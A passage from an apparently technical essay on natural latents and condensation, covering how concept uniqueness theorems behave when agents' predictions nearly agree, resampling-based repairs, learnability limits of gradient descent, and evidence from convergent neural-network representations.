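With only two observables, though, condensation faces the same existence problem. A model of X and Y then has a shared latent Z and two private ones, A and B. Z and A together determine X, while Z and B determine Y. For each set of observables, consider the excess of the score over the entropy:

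- For X alone, the excess is H(Z,A) − H(X), which is at least H(Z|X).
- For Y alone, it is H(Z,B) − H(Y), which is at least H(Z|Y).
- For X and Y together, it is H(Z) + H(A|Z) + H(B|Z) − H(X,Y), which is at least I(X;Y|Z).

Z is therefore a deterministic natural latent whose errors are no larger than the three excesses. So if every natural latent has large errors, every condensation has large excesses. For a hundred noisy pairs with a 10 percent chance of a flip, the excesses add up to at least 27 bits.

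Eisenstat also has a theorem for imperfect scores. It compares a concept in one model with a slightly larger group of concepts in the other, because some of the information may be in neighbouring concepts. Like the theory of natural latents, condensation assumes that the agents already agree about some given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

### Agents who almost agree

Real agents rarely make identical predictions, and even when Alice's and Bob's predictions are close, their natural latents need not be. Wentworth (2024) gives an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

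A channel takes a random string of a million bits, X, and outputs a string of the same length, Y. Y equals X if the channel works, and is random and independent of X if the channel is broken. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to the channel being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to it working.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the channel works | 1 − 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
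| Latent | X | A constant |
| Mediation error, in bits | 0 | About 2⁻³⁰ |
| Larger redundancy error, in bits | About 2⁻³⁰ | 0 |
| Information in the latent, in bits | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Alice's only error comes from the case where the channel is broken, when Y gives no information about X and she lacks a million bits. This case has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so her error is a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 2⁻³⁰ bits. Bob's error is about the same size, because his constant fails to explain a million bits of dependence in the equally unlikely case that the channel works.

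The KL divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction. If the strings match, Alice gave that outcome about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob did, and if they don't match, the ratio is reversed. So two distributions that are 50 bits apart have nearly perfect natural latents that differ by a million bits. Longer strings make the mismatch worse. If the strings are a billion bits long, increasing the divergence to only 60 bits keeps the errors at about 2⁻³⁰.

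Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but Alice and Bob disagree strongly, as each is almost certain that the other is wrong. This construction requires that, because if Bob gave the working channel even a 1 percent chance, his constant latent would have a mediation error of about 10,000 bits. The example rules out any general bound in which the difference between the latents is proportional to the KL divergence, but it doesn't show that slight differences of opinion lead to different concepts.

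Such a bound would have been useful for comparing people with AI systems. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper noted that even a superintelligence may not predict some parts of the world much better than people do. If the theorems held under approximate agreement, human concepts for those parts would have to correspond to some of the superintelligence's. Wentworth and Lorell replied that their theorems don't always hold under approximate agreement. Small differences in prediction also add up, so two agents who differ by 0.01 bits per observation differ by 50 bits after 5000.

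### Choosing latents that survive disagreement

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also offers a partial repair, in which each agent's latent consists of resampled copies of the observables, as in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. Alice's new copy of X nearly always equals Y. Bob's is nearly always random, but has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of equalling Y. The amount of information in their latents still differs by about a million bits. However, for fixed observed strings, the distributions from which the agents draw their new copies diverge by only about 100 bits.

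A July 2024 addition to the post shows that this works in general. Let P and Q be the two agents' distributions over n observables. For observations drawn from P, the average divergence between their resampled latents is at most

n · D(P‖Q).

The agents draw the n new copies separately, so the divergence is a sum of n terms. Each term measures how differently the agents predict one observable from the others. By the chain rule, D(P‖Q) equals that term plus the divergence between the agents' predictions about the other observables, so no term can exceed D(P‖Q), and the sum is at most n·D(P‖Q). In the example, which has two strings and D(P‖Q) = 50 bits, the sum equals this bound of 100 bits.

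The factor of n cannot be improved for arbitrary distributions, although Wentworth calls it mediocre and expects that someone could improve it considerably. In one counterexample, there are n long strings, and a working channel makes the last one the bitwise parity of the others. Any n − 1 of the strings look random to both agents, so the agents disagree by the full 50 bits about each string given the others, for a total of 50n bits.

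Three identical copies give the opposite result. Once Bob sees two matching strings, he is practically certain the channel works and predicts that the third will match. Alice predicts the same, so their resampled latents are almost identical, even though the bound is 150 bits. A better bound would therefore need an additional assumption, perhaps that the observables have a good natural latent under strong redundancy.

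The original example has an even simpler repair, which is to let Γ be the common string if X and Y match, and blank otherwise. Under either agent's distribution, someone who sees one string is uncertain only about whether the other matches, so each redundancy error is about 2⁻⁴⁴ bits. The mediation error is negligible. Γ is a nearly perfect natural latent for both Alice and Bob, with a total error about ten thousand times smaller than that of the latents they started with. They disagree about how likely Γ is to be blank, but they agree on what each value of Γ means.

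A later theorem covers this kind of case. If a latent is approximately natural for a mixture of several models whatever their weights, it is also approximately natural for each model separately. Γ nearly meets this condition, because its redundancy errors never exceed 1 bit whatever probability we give to the working channel. But the theorem assumes that such a latent exists, and the definition of a natural latent doesn't require Alice and Bob to choose it over the ones in the table.

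Some readers doubted that the original behaviour needed repairing. One described two rival theories of how to predict brain activity. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment might contain little information, but it could completely change the concepts that researchers use. Another compared the example to a phase change, where we should expect concepts to change abruptly, but hoped such points would be rare. A third suggested that a realistic agent would keep one set of concepts for each theory and assign probabilities to the theories, instead of looking for one latent that covers both.

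These replies are reasonable for the channel, where Alice and Bob believe in different worlds. If the channel's condition is permanent, one transmission is enough to make them agree. But the replies don't supply a theorem for the second premise. To apply the uniqueness results to agents who only roughly agree, we would need a measure of disagreement that distinguishes incompatible theories from similar ones. One commenter suggested comparing the results the agents expect from intervening in the world, since concepts are partly for controlling things.

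### What learners find

Even if a natural latent exists and the agents make the same predictions, the agents might not represent it in a usable form. *The Plan* describes a "mind-first" approach that would look for general laws about how patterns in data become structures in a trained network. Wentworth considers this area much more open than the study of physical systems.

Learning can fail to find a latent that exists. Let X and Y be strings of 1000 bits, random except that both contain an even number of ones or both contain an odd number. Whether the number is odd or even is an exact deterministic natural latent that carries 1 bit of information. It is hard to learn because any 999 bits of a string give no information about it. A comment under *The Plan* explains that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, improves a solution in small steps, so it can assemble a mechanism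 with 1000 parts if smaller pieces are useful by themselves. If no part helps until all of them are in place, the number of search steps grows exponentially with the number of parts. A network that missed this latent would lose only 1 bit of predictive accuracy, so training would put little pressure on it to find the latent.

Another commenter argued that some concepts depend on the mind that uses them, so love and humour may be natural for people but not for an AI system with a different architecture, even if both can predict human behaviour. The translation theorem partly answers this. If a concept is a natural latent over what people do, any model that explains all the dependence in that behaviour must contain it. But the theorem doesn't establish that love is such a latent, and the AI system's representation of it might be spread across many variables that serve other purposes.

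### What shared representations would show

Wentworth and Lorell's evidence about neural networks includes *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are, the third premise looks more plausible. But the data or the training method could also explain the convergence.

The critic who described physics as a patchwork emphasises that current networks learn from photographs, text and code that people produced, at scales people care about. Satellite images and medical scans add variety, but people also designed the instruments and chose where to point them. The critic finds the evidence for convergence strongest for simple features such as edge detectors, which are close to the mathematically best way to encode small image patches, and weaker for concepts such as dogs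 and trees.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show how the training method can produce agreement. They study deep linear networks, which are neural networks whose layers only multiply by matrices, placed between two fixed invertible matrices. Most of the solutions that minimise the training error don't match one another. But stochastic gradient descent, which takes noisy steps based on small samples of the data, adds a slight hidden bias towards a solution that is unique up to rotation and scale. Two networks of different widths and depths therefore end up with the same representation in every layer, even if they trained on different data. The result fails if the data are unrelated, or if training uses the full dataset at every step, which removes the noise.

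This explains why networks may learn the same geometry when the data permit many. Natural latents concern information, not geometry, so if one network's representation is a complicated but reversible recoding of another's, the two contain the same latent, even though a test for rotated copies would find little similarity. Conversely, a perfect match doesn't show that a natural latent exists. Suppose two networks both store the whole of X, a string of 1000 bits, and Y is a copy of X with a 10 percent chance of flipping each bit. Their representations are identical, but using X as the latent gives a redundancy error of 469 bits, and no latent for X and Y has a total error below about 270 bits.

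Shared representations are more informative when the networks see different parts of the world. Suppose one network computes R from X alone, and another computes R′ from Y alone. Since R′ is a function of Y,

H(R|Y) ≤ H(R|R′).

So if R′ nearly determines R, then Y nearly determines it too, and R is an approximate redund. A network trained only on images and one trained only on text could provide this kind of evidence if we tested them on matching pairs of pictures and captions. We would still have to check that the pictures and captions are nearly independent once we know R. Otherwise, R might be only a small part of what they share.

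Related work looks for high-level variables inside networks. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) presents a method that recovers such variables from low-level measurements without a person proposing them first. In a small network trained on a divisibility task, one recovered factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with a concept relevant to the task. Two other concepts scored 0.55 and 0.32 on a different measure, compared with at most 0.14 for control concepts that the network had no reason to use. According to the paper, a low score is hard to interpret because the network may have solved the problem another way. These results concern the causes of one network's output, so they don't show whether the recovered variables satisfy mediation and redundancy over parts of the world.

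A direct test would measure the three errors of a candidate latent on real data. Redundancy is easier to test than mediation. If we train a model to predict the latent from X alone, its average loss is an upper bound on H(L|X), so a good predictor is enough to show that the error is small. For mediation, we need to show that X and Y are no longer dependent once we know the latent. If a model predicts Y better from X and the latent than from the latent alone, some dependence remains, but if there is no improvement, the model may have failed to learn the dependence. In the example with odd and even strings, a network trained by gradient descent would probably fail to learn the connection between X and Y, and we would wrongly conclude that a constant was a perfect natural latent.
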